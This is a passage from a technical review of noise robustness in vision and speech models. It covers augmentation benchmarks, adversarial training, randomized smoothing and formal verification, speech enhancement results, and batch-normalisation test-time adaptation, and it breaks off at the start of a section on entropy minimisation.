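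The set of possible noises is open-ended, and without an agreed list of noises and their frequencies, it is also hard to say which of two methods is more robust in general. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that nobody can be certain how often corruptions occur in the real world. The choice of test set can also change the ranking. Patch Gaussian beats stylised images by three points on ImageNet-C but loses to them by almost one on ImageNet-C-bar.

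A second reason is that noise for one task can be the signal for another, so no method can safely ignore every change. Fog is noise to a system that looks for pedestrians, but a visibility sensor has to measure it. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) gives an example in which fine detail is the signal. Compression and resizing barely affect what a person sees in a photograph, but they alter the pixel-level statistics that help to separate generated pictures from real ones. Under blur, noise, cropping or compression, several earlier detectors often scored below 0.5 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail may be better at recognising dogs in grainy photographs, but it would be a poor starting point for a detector of generated images.

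This means no single model can ignore all changes and still serve every task. Some information about which changes matter has to come from the labels, the training data or the engineer who selects the edits. But a general technique only has to improve robustness across applications, and the same changes count as noise in many of them. For example, grain, blur and raindrops are irrelevant to almost anyone trying to identify the object in a picture.

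The no-free-lunch theorem, which is sometimes cited in this debate, has a similar limit. It implies that better performance on some inputs must come with worse performance on others. Geirhos and colleagues reply that only natural images with distortions matter here, and these are a narrow subset of all possible inputs. A method can do well on all of them and do worse only on inputs that never occur.

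The third argument is that benchmarks can overstate how well robustness carries over. Mintun and colleagues compare the training edits to a training set and the test corruptions to a test set. Both are tiny, with around ten basic edits and 15 corruptions. Researchers who try many methods on the same 15 corruptions will tend to keep the methods that happen to suit those corruptions. Even tests on held-out corruptions are often weaker than they sound. *BIRD* (2025) transfers robustness from one network to another. It trains the first on the standard ImageNet-C corruptions and tests the second on the benchmark's four extra ones. Mintun and colleagues consider these four too similar to the main set for a test of this kind. For example, speckle noise resembles the other pixel noises, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur.

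Because benchmarks are narrow, published gains overstate general robustness, and researchers have had little reason to look for broader methods. Such methods may still exist, and testing against more kinds of noise would reduce the problem.

Human vision is the best-known evidence that general robustness is possible. People were more robust than three standard networks under nearly all of the 12 distortions that Geirhos and colleagues tested, and they could not have met many of those distortions before. But people have had a lifetime of seeing through rain, dusk and dirty windows, so their vision reflects very broad training as well as a different design. Their 2018 lead over networks is also out of date, since the best models have now matched or beaten people on the unfamiliar distortions of LAION-C. Those results weaken the case that human vision is special, but they are further evidence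 that general robustness is achievable.

Broad augmentation has had partial success too. AutoAugment was optimised only for clean accuracy, yet in Yin and colleagues' tests it improved accuracy on all but one of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, even without its brightness and contrast edits. It still made the network less robust at some frequencies. On ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions were selected to be unlike the usual ones, DeepAugment and AugMix together removed about a sixth of the ordinary network's errors. The lowest error in that study, 39.2%, came from a larger model pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures, so large-scale pretraining is another candidate for a general technique.

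## Worst-case training and mathematical guarantees

Training on chosen corruptions protects a network mainly against similar ones. An alternative is to protect it against every change below a certain size, so that nobody has to list the expected kinds of noise. The limit must be small, because a large enough change can turn a picture of one object into a picture of another. Ordinary noise is usually much larger than this limit, but it isn't designed to fool the network. Researchers hope that protecting against the worst small change also reduces errors under such noise.

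For a linear classifier, the distance to the nearest error determines the error rate under Gaussian noise. With $\sigma=0.1$, doubling that distance from 0.23 to 0.46 lowers the error rate from 1% to about two in a million.

Ford and colleagues extend the argument to classifiers of any shape using the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from geometry. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. So if most noisy copies are far from any error, errors must be rare. But the theorem uses distances from the noisy copies, while worst-case protection is usually measured from the clean image, so a classifier can be safe close to the clean image and still fail further out.

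This happened with a handwritten-digit classifier that Ford and colleagues tested. Training had made it robust to small changes, apparently by teaching it to treat every pixel as either black or white, which erases small changes but not large ones. Under pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, it scored 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for the worst small change to each training image and trains the network on the result. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\varepsilon$ for the permitted size of the change, the objective is

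$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The size can be the length of the whole change or the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of 8/255 on the latter means that no value moves by more than eight of the 255 steps between black and white. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Start with no change to the image, or with a random one inside the limit.
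2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Move the change a short step in that direction. If it now exceeds the limit, replace it with the nearest permitted change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often about ten times.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed image, using the original label.

Unlike the generator in adversarial noise training, this search fits the change to each individual image. Ten repetitions take roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training, but a single repetition only doubles the computation and works well enough when the limit on the change is small.

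### Three studies, three answers

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 8/255 raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.3% to 80.9%. The gain came from the eight noise and blur corruptions, on which average accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. On the other seven, it fell from 85% to 82%. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% under the strongest reduction in contrast, and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the thickest fog.

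Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, found that adversarial training did not improve average robustness to common perturbations. They trained networks to distinguish five kinds of animal and tested them under ten perturbations, including rotation, shifts and hidden patches. They measured robustness as accuracy under a perturbation divided by clean accuracy. An ordinary network averaged 0.85, and four adversarially trained networks averaged 0.84 or 0.85. The researchers concluded that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent.

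Their detailed results don't support the word "independent". In one of the four networks, adversarial training raised the score from 0.81 to 0.95 under Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 under blur, but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.75 under reduced contrast and from 0.89 to 0.81 under shifts. Its effects were large but happened to cancel. Only two of the ten perturbations were noise or blur, compared with eight of Ford and colleagues' fifteen, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The losses under reduced contrast and in fog fit the frequency account.

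The limit $\varepsilon$ also matters. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports that earlier studies mostly used published networks with limits suited to attacks and never adjusted them for ordinary noise. The paper's own network scored 73.8% on CIFAR-10-C with a limit of 8/255, slightly worse than ordinary training, and 82.7% with a limit of 1/255. A larger limit lowers clean accuracy, and beyond some point that loss outweighs the gain in robustness.

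The table gives some of their results as percentage accuracy. ImageNet-100 contains every tenth class of ImageNet. "Length" and "largest change" are the two ways to measure $\varepsilon$.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, largest change | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
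| Adversarial, length | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| Gaussian noise on all images | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |

The gain of almost nine points on tiny photographs shrinks to one point on larger ones. Kireev and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test corruptions, but choosing them on separate corruptions gave the same results. AugMix does much better on both datasets. So does adding Gaussian noise to half the training images, although this method has an advantage because the test includes Gaussian noise.

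The two Gaussian rows show that leaving half of each batch clean helps, by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet-100. Rusak and colleagues' experiments lacked evidence on this. A network trained only on noisy images specialises in one strength of noise. When Kireev and colleagues trained one at $\sigma=0.05$, its loss was lowest near that strength and rose again for weaker noise. Adversarial training did not have this problem.

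Adversarial training can still improve accuracy on corrupted images when combined with other methods. Kireev and colleagues developed a variant that searches for the worst change to the values at several layers inside the network, instead of to the pixels. Adding it to AugMix with the consistency loss raised accuracy on corrupted images from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.3% to 61.1% on ImageNet-100, where accuracy on clean images fell by 1.3 points.

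### Gradient penalties and Lipschitz bounds

If the permitted change is very small, the search for the worst one has a simple solution. The loss rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the length of its gradient:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|$$

An engineer can therefore skip the search and add a penalty on the gradient to the loss. Bishop showed that training with weak noise amounts to a similar penalty. But in Kireev and colleagues' comparison, a gradient penalty had only a limited effect on performance on corrupted images, even after they tuned its strength. The gradient describes the loss only for very small changes to a training image, and the changes that matter in practice are larger.

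A Lipschitz bound applies everywhere. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if its value never changes by more than $K$ times the distance between two inputs:

$$|g(x)-g(x')|\le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

Let $g$ be the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. If $g = 2$ and $K = 4$, no change to the input shorter than $g/K = 0.5$ can alter the answer.

Finding a useful $K$ for a deep network is difficult. The simplest method is to multiply the layers' constants. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024, and a lead of 10 guarantees a radius of only about 0.01. The true constant may be far smaller, since the input that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes such bounds as very loose for networks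 that can represent complicated functions.

Engineers can instead force every layer to have a constant of at most 1, but this makes fine distinctions harder to learn. Suppose two pictures with different correct labels are 0.4 apart. If the lead can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the leads of the correct labels on the two pictures add up to at most 0.4. The training loss rewards large leads, so the network tends to favour coarse differences between classes over small ones. This helps against noise that hides fine detail, but it lowers accuracy when the correct label depends on that detail.

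### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing limits sensitivity without constraining the network. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the network gives label A to a copy of $x$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For any network, $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Label A keeps its majority until $p$ falls to one half, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)=0$, so no change to $x$ shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ can remove that majority.

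Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly more general formula, in which $p_A$ is the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is $0.5\times2.33$, or about 1.16. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm estimates them:

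1. Train the network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as the candidate.
3. Classify another 100,000 copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
4. From the count, compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
5. If the bound is above one half, return the label with the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise return no answer.

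The result is a certificate, which is normally a proof that no input change within a stated range can alter the output. Here the certificate has a 0.1% risk of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needed only about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

These guarantees substantially reduce accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet pictures correctly. With $\sigma=0.25$, Cohen and colleagues' version classified 67% correctly and certified 49% at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma=0.5$, it classified 57% correctly and certified 37% at a radius of 1, and with $\sigma=1$, it classified 44% correctly and certified 12% at a radius of 3.

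### What a radius of 1.16 covers

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore has a typical length of $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 39, which is more than thirty times the certified radius. Even brightening the whole picture by 1/255, which nobody would notice, is a change of length 1.5 and also exceeds the radius.

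Better mathematics alone would not close this gap. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change longer than $R$, some classifier with the same probabilities changes its smoothed answer. More smoothing noise would not help either, because certifying a radius of 39 with $p_A=0.99$ would require a $\sigma$ of about 17, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

Larger radii can also include changes that alter what an image shows. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* with a photograph of a rose hip. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change in saturation leave it recognisable, while another change with the same largest pixel difference turns it into a picture of something else. A model robust to every change within a radius that includes the noise would therefore also have to answer "rose hip" for a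 picture that no longer shows one. The paper proposes measuring how far a change points towards training images of other classes, which gives low values to noise, blur and compression even when those changes are large.

The certificate is still useful for small faults of any shape. A radius of 1.16 covers one completely wrong colour value anywhere in the picture. It also covers rounding all values to 256 levels, which moves each value by at most half a step and the whole image by a distance of at most 0.76. An engineer who changes the software that decodes or resizes images could use the certificate to rule out a different answer, as long as the total difference stays within the radius.

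For ordinary noise, the count in step 3 is more useful than the radius. A lower bound of 0.99 on $p_A$ means that the network gives the same label to at least 99% of copies with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.5$, which has a length of about 194. The count directly measures robustness to strong grain, for one picture and one kind of noise.

### Formal verification with intervals

Formal verification, which the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers, proves a property for every input in a stated range, with no sampling. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Take two pixel values, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$, and a network with two neurons:

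$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad s=h_1-h_2$$

The network answers "A" if $s$ is positive. On the clean input, $s=1.0-0.2=0.8$. If noise moves each pixel by up to 0.1, $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. Then $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.4. So $s$ is at least $0.8-0.4=0.4$, which proves that the answer stays "A".

If the noise can reach 0.25, the method fails. In that case $h_1$ is at least 0.5 and $h_2$ is at most 0.7, so the calculation only guarantees that $s$ is at least −0.2, even though $s$ never falls below 0.3. The bound is too low because it uses the lowest $x_1$ for the first neuron and the highest $x_1$ for the second, and one pixel cannot have both values at once.

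Splitting the range solves this. If $x_1$ lies between 0.35 and 0.6, then $h_1$ is at least 0.5 and $h_2$ at most 0.45. If it lies between 0.6 and 0.85, $h_1$ is at least 0.75 and $h_2$ at most 0.7. In both halves $s$ is at least 0.05, so the property holds over the whole range. But halving the range of every input gives four boxes for two pixels and $2^{150{,}528}$ for a colour photograph. Practical tools therefore split only where it helps most. They also track how each neuron depends on the inputs, which makes the bounds much less pessimistic even before splitting.

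### Which networks and noises the proofs reach

Developers of such tools compete every year on a common set of tasks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 3,618 tasks, each with a network, a property to verify and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won, as it did in 2025. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

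Most of the image classifiers in the competition are small by current standards. Those for CIFAR-100 and reduced ImageNet pictures have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Two vision transformers, a type of network common in current image models, have about 70,000 each because the organisers of that task had to shrink them. These two classify only 60% and 62% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their tasks allow each pixel value to change by at most 1/255, about a twenty-fifth of the standard deviation of Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$.

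The largest network is VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. DINOv3 has about fifty times as many. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes VGG16's tasks, which range from changing one pixel to changing all of them.

Blur and rotation can be easier to verify than pixel noise because a few numbers describe them completely. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) relies on simple blurring filters, which average over a square whose side is a whole number of pixels. A picture 224 pixels wide therefore has at most 223 blurred versions, and a tool can check every one. This method does not extend to a blur whose width varies continuously.

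*veriFIRE* (2026) describes a way to verify an industrial wildfire detector against continuous blur. The engineers trained a small network to imitate the sensor manufacturer's blur formula. It takes four numbers (two for position, one for the spread of the blur and one for the brightness of the target) and produces a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. They placed this network in front of the detector and verified the two as one, so the verification tool has to search over four numbers instead of all the pixels. The proof applies to the network's approximation of the blur, not to the formula itself, but the engineers consider the approximation error negligible compared with the sensor's own noise.

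A rotation has only one parameter, its angle. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) splits rotations of up to 40 degrees in either direction into 200 narrow ranges. For a small digit classifier, the verification tool verified 82.1% of these ranges but only 15% of the images, because proving an image robust requires verifying all 200 ranges.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends such proofs to a camera that moves in three dimensions in front of a flat scene, such as a traffic sign. The method computes each pixel's value at a number of angles and draws straight lines above and below the results. A Lipschitz constant limits how far the value can stray between those angles, and the lines are shifted outwards to allow for this variation. A verification tool then checks the network for all pixel values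 between the lines.

When the camera rolled by up to 5 degrees, which rotates the picture, they could certify 61% of digits and 69% of CIFAR-10 images. When it turned sideways by up to 5 degrees, which changes the perspective, they could certify 25% and 7%. They certified no traffic signs in either case, partly because the tool often ran out of time on them. For a network that indicates to pilots whether the runway is visible, they certified 1% of images under rotations of up to 1 degree. Engineers have no guarantee for the uncertified images, although the network may still classify them correctly.

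The same technique might also work for fog. In the optical model that Kar and colleagues use, if the distance to every object is known, the only unknown is the fog's thickness, so each pixel again depends on a single number. Fog with drifting patches would require many more numbers.

### Statistical verification

Statistical verification bounds the probability of failure under a stated noise model rather than giving certainty. The tester draws images and noise at random, runs the network, counts the errors and calculates the bound as for any series of independent trials. If the network gets all of 100,000 trials right, the tester can be 99.9% confident that its failure rate is below 0.007%.

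The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for a network of any size and for any noise that a computer can generate, including fog, blur and several corruptions at once. The three million trials needed to support a failure rate of one in a million would take less than an hour at the speed of Cohen and colleagues' experiment, about 900 noisy copies per second. Some verification tools now include related methods. Kaulen and colleagues describe one in NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, that can handle larger networks than the tool's exact methods can but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

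New noise is easy to generate, but the tester also needs many different images, because a million noisy copies of one photograph give a very precise failure rate for that photograph but almost no information about other photographs.

The bound also depends on the noise model. Suppose a tester models a camera's grain as independent from pixel to pixel, but the real sensor also produces faint horizontal stripes when hot. More trials with the same noise model would never reveal the mismatch.

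## Cleaning the input and adapting the model in use

Training against noise has to happen before anyone knows what the noise will be. Engineers can also wait until noisy inputs arrive, then either clean them before the model processes them or adapt the model to them.

### The Wiener filter

Norbert Wiener solved one version of the cleaning problem in the 1940s. In his version a recording is the sum of a wanted signal and unrelated noise, and the engineer knows how much power each has at every frequency. The filter multiplies each frequency by a gain $g$. If the signal has power $S$ at that frequency and the noise has power $N$, the expected squared error is

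$$(1-g)^2S+g^2N$$

The term with $S$ is the signal that the filter removes, and the term with $N$ is the noise that it lets through. Their sum is smallest at

$$g=\frac{S}{S+N}$$

Where the signal is nine times as powerful as the noise, the filter's gain is 0.9 and the recording hardly changes. At equal power the gain is 0.5. Where the noise is nine times as powerful as the signal, the gain is 0.1, which cuts the squared error from 9 to 0.9 times the signal's power. Of that 0.9, lost signal accounts for 0.81 and leftover noise for 0.09. So where noise is strong, even the best linear filter removes most of the signal along with the noise.

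No other linear filter has a lower average squared error, and if the signal and noise are both Gaussian, no nonlinear method does either. The same formula handles engine hum, tape hiss and radio static if the engineer can supply the spectra of the signal and the noise. Few techniques against noise are as general, but its assumptions rarely hold for AI systems' inputs.

The spectrum of an image varies from place to place. A clear sky has almost no fine detail and a brick wall has a lot, so a gain that suits the average picture blurs the wall and leaves grain in the sky. Fog replaces part of the light from each object, so it isn't noise added independently of the image. The spectrum of speech changes many times a second, and the filter has to estimate it from the noisy recording. That works for steady noise such as a fan, but a slammed door is over before the filter can measure it. If the noise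 is another person's voice, the two spectra are similar, and at equal loudness the filter just turns both voices down by half. Text has no spectrum because letters can't be added together.

### Spelling correction

Spelling correctors strike a similar balance with probabilities instead of power. If someone has typed $t$, the probability that they meant the word $w$ is

$$P(w\mid t)\propto P(w)\,P(t\mid w)$$

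Here $P(w)$ is how common the word is, and $P(t\mid w)$ is a noise model of typing. Suppose that "John" is 50 times as common as "Jon", and that people who mean "John" leave out the "h" once in a thousand times. When "Jon" comes in, the odds that the writer meant "John" are 50 × 0.001 to 1, a probability of about 5%, so the corrector leaves the name alone. If an engineer expects careless typists and sets that error rate to 5%, the probability of "John" rises to about 72%, and the corrector changes every correctly typed "Jon" to "John".

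The surrounding sentence can improve the estimate of $P(w)$, but a corrector may still change rare names, part numbers and drug names because they look like misspellings of more common terms. A corrector tuned for text with many typos will do the most damage to these terms, and a model that receives only the corrected text cannot recover the originals.

### Learned cleaners

Engineers train a denoising network by adding noise to clean pictures or recordings and teaching the network to turn each noisy version back into the clean one. If the loss is the squared error, the best output is the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one. When the signal and noise are both Gaussian, the Wiener filter computes this average. For pictures, the average tends to be blurry. If the noise makes a handwritten digit equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, the average is a 3 with the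 left side of an 8 drawn at half strength, a shape that was not in the classifier's training data.

Many speech enhancers divide a recording into short time slices and frequency bands, then compute a gain for each band in each slice with a neural network. This is close to a Wiener filter whose gains change as the speech changes. Some engineers train the network to match the clean recording, and others train it to raise a score that predicts how listeners would rate the sound quality.

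Generative restoration produces one plausible clean version instead of an average. A diffusion model learns to remove noise in many small steps, and it can start from the noisy input and end with a sharp picture or a natural-sounding voice. The result can be convincing but wrong. *Robust Speech Recognition with Schrödinger Bridge-Based Speech Enhancement* (Nasretdinov, Korostik and Jukić, 2025) notes that generative models can produce speech-like sounds in very noisy passages. Diffusion is also slow. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that cleaning images with a diffusion model before classifying them is 810 times slower than classifying them directly. At that rate, a picture that takes 10 milliseconds to classify directly would take about eight seconds.

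A cleaner applies general knowledge of what clean inputs look like, but it cannot add information about the particular input it is cleaning. A model trained on plenty of noisy data may already have that general knowledge, in which case cleaning helps little and can remove information the model uses. For example, the networks that Yin and colleagues trained only on fine detail, which a denoiser is most likely to smooth away, still recognised about half of their pictures.

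Cleaning the input can also add new errors. *How bad are artifacts?* (2022) splits the errors of a speech enhancer into leftover noise and artefacts, where an artefact is any error that no mixture of the original speech and noise could produce. *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024) varied the proportions of these errors by hand and found that artefacts harmed speech recognition much more than leftover noise did.

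### Whether enhancement helps modern speech recognisers

In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) report the most one-sided result. They work at EkaCare, an Indian company that transcribes medical consultations. They added noise to 500 recordings of mock consultations and ran four speech recognisers with and without MetricGAN+, an enhancer trained to improve perceived quality. The enhancer raised the word error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. Even on the original recordings, with no added noise, the rate rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points.

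That is strong evidence against MetricGAN+ as a default, but it covers only one enhancer and artificial noise, and the hospital sounds were never more than a tenth as powerful as the voice. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) tested five enhancers, three based on diffusion or a related process, on louder noise. All five lowered the accuracy of NVIDIA's Parakeet recogniser and of every version of OpenAI's Whisper tested. Twenty human listeners also did worse, getting 85.6% of the words right in the noisy recordings and at most 81.2% after enhancement. Two recognisers with less exposure to noise, QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0, mostly did better with enhancement. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the large recognisers' training data contains plenty of noisy speech but hardly any enhanced speech with artefacts.

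An enhancer's effect also depends on how closely its training noise matches the actual noise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, trained an enhancer on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard collection of noisy speech. On test recordings from the same collection, it lowered Whisper's word error rate from 3.12% to 2.34%. On CHiME-4, which contains speech recorded on a tablet in buses, cafés and streets, the same enhancer raised the error rate from 6.48% to 15.75%.

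Nasretdinov and colleagues made the best case for enhancement. They simulated rooms with echo and noise, including noise more powerful than the voice, and trained and tested the enhancer on the same kind of simulation. Their generative enhancer lowered the word error rate of one NVIDIA recogniser from 25.9% to 15.4%, with improvements at every noise level. Missing words fell from 20.4% to 5.1%, but wrong words rose from 5.2% to 9.7%. In a medical record, a wrong word may be worse than a gap because the reader has no sign of the error.

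Enhancement is most clearly useful when the noise is another voice. Recognisers transcribe whatever speech they receive, and ordinary noise suppressors keep all of it. In *The Voice on the Line*, Zolkepli (2026) tested voice isolators, which use a few seconds of the caller's voice to remove everybody else's. On 265 real recordings with a second speaker, the recogniser Parakeet got 23.2% of the words wrong, nearly all of them because it transcribed the other person. VoxLock, an open isolator, reduced this to 5.0%. Zolkepli's own isolator, developed at the call-centre company Scicom, did about as well on these recordings and better on meetings.

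But an isolator can also remove the caller's speech. On calls where nobody else was speaking, so any change to the audio was damage, Zolkepli's isolator had an error rate of 5.6% and VoxLock had 2.9%. An earlier version of the new isolator removed 23% of the caller's first three seconds of speech. Training it to output silence while a stranger talks for a long time also made it more likely to suppress a caller who was alone.

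The table lists some of these results as word error rates, in per cent. For de Oliveira and colleagues, it gives the result with the best of the five enhancers for each recogniser.

| Study | Recordings | Recogniser | Not cleaned | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | VoiceBank-DEMAND | Whisper | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Li and colleagues | CHiME-4, real noise | Whisper | 6.5 | 15.8 |
| Li and colleagues | CHiME-4, real noise | wav2vec 2.0 | 42.2 | 30.9 |
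| de Oliveira and colleagues | Loud added noise | Parakeet | 5.0 | 10.2 |
| de Oliveira and colleagues | Loud added noise | QuartzNet | 41.8 | 27.3 |
| Chondhekar and colleagues | Hospital noise, 10 dB | Whisper | 8.8 | 25.8 |
| Nasretdinov and colleagues | Simulated noisy rooms | Parakeet | 20.1 | 13.0 |
| Zolkepli | Second voice | Parakeet | 23.2 | 5.0 |

Cleaning helped wherever the recogniser had got at least a fifth of the words wrong without it. At lower error rates, it helped only on VoiceBank-DEMAND, the collection the enhancer had trained on. This is only a tendency. With Demucs, a weaker enhancer, Li and colleagues saw the error rate of wav2vec 2.0 on CHiME-4 rise from 42% to 59%. A high error rate can also have causes other than noise. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (Islam, Nahar and Hamid, 2026) applied SAM-Audio, a general tool for separating sounds, to Bengali YouTube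 videos, and Whisper's error rate rose from 66% to 77%.

Sound quality is a poor guide to choosing an enhancer. On English recordings, SAM-Audio brought the signal closer to the clean original by 3.7 decibels on average, yet the error rate of a small Whisper model rose from 10.5% to 21.7%. (Two larger Whisper models made more errors than there were words even on the unprocessed English recordings, which suggests a fault in the set-up, so their results are weak evidence.) In de Oliveira and colleagues' test, human listeners were least accurate, at 69%, with the diffusion model that had the highest automatic quality score.

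Speech recorded inside MRI machines offers a rare test of speech enhancers on noise their developers had not prepared for. In *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI*, Chou, Foley and colleagues (2026) applied three existing enhancers to such recordings without retraining them. RE-USE, which NVIDIA trained on many types of degradation, lowered the word error rate in 11 of 15 comparisons. Denoiser, an older enhancer, raised it in 13. Broad training therefore seems to help input-cleaning models handle unfamiliar noise, as it helps classifiers, though some of these differences may be due to chance.

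### Mixing the noisy recording back in

A simple remedy for artefacts is to add some of the noisy recording $y$ to the enhanced one $\hat x$:

$$\bar x=w\,y+(1-w)\,\hat x$$

With $w=0.5$, the artefacts drop to a quarter of their power, while the speech stays at about the same level because both versions contain it. Some noise returns, but noise harms recognition less than artefacts do.

Li and colleagues choose the weight by running the recogniser on both versions and comparing its confidence. Confidences of 0.9 for the noisy version and 0.6 for the enhanced one give $w=0.9/1.5=0.6$. On the real CHiME-4 recordings, the mixture slightly lowered Whisper's error rate, from 6.48% for untouched audio to 5.86%. For wav2vec 2.0, the error rate was 24.0% with the mixture, 30.9% with enhanced audio and 42.2% with untouched audio. With Demucs as the enhancer, the mixture gave Whisper an error rate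 of 6.60%, marginally worse than no enhancement. The method needs no training, but the recogniser has to run three times.

Engineers who can retrain a speech recogniser may not need to clean its input. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that diffusion enhancement helped an unmodified Whisper recognise impaired speech, but generally brought no further improvement after Whisper had been trained on such speech.

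### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation changes the model instead of the input, using the unlabelled inputs that it receives in service. The simplest form relies on batch normalisation, a step inside many image networks. For each internal feature $z$, the network subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

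$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Normally $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the training images and then stay fixed. Suppose a feature had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, so that a value of 6 became +1. If lower contrast in use halves all the feature's values, the 6 becomes a 3, and the old statistics turn it into −0.5, as if the feature were weaker than average. On the new images, the feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and these statistics turn the 3 into +1 again.

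Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, applied this correction to ImageNet-C. It lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. That is about as much as Rusak and colleagues had gained by training with noise, but the correction required no training or knowledge of the corruption. It also helped a model already trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, lowering its mCE from 53.6 to 45.4.

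A handful of images gives only a rough estimate of the new statistics, so Schneider and colleagues blend the two sets. For $n$ new images, the mean becomes

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

and the variance follows the same rule. The number $N$ sets how much the training statistics count. With $N=16$, a single new image gets a weight of 1/17, and even that lowered mCE to 71.4. Eight images brought it to 65.0. Without the training statistics, it took about eight images just to match the unadapted network.

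All 25 standard networks that Schneider and colleagues tested improved, usually by around ten points. But of the networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, one did not change and the largest became slightly worse, with its mCE rising from 45.7 to 47.3. Many newer networks lack batch normalisation, so this correction cannot be applied to them in the same form.

### Minimising entropy

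Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further and adjusted $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as well. Without labels they could not compute the usual loss, so they used the entropy of the predicted probabilities $p_c$:

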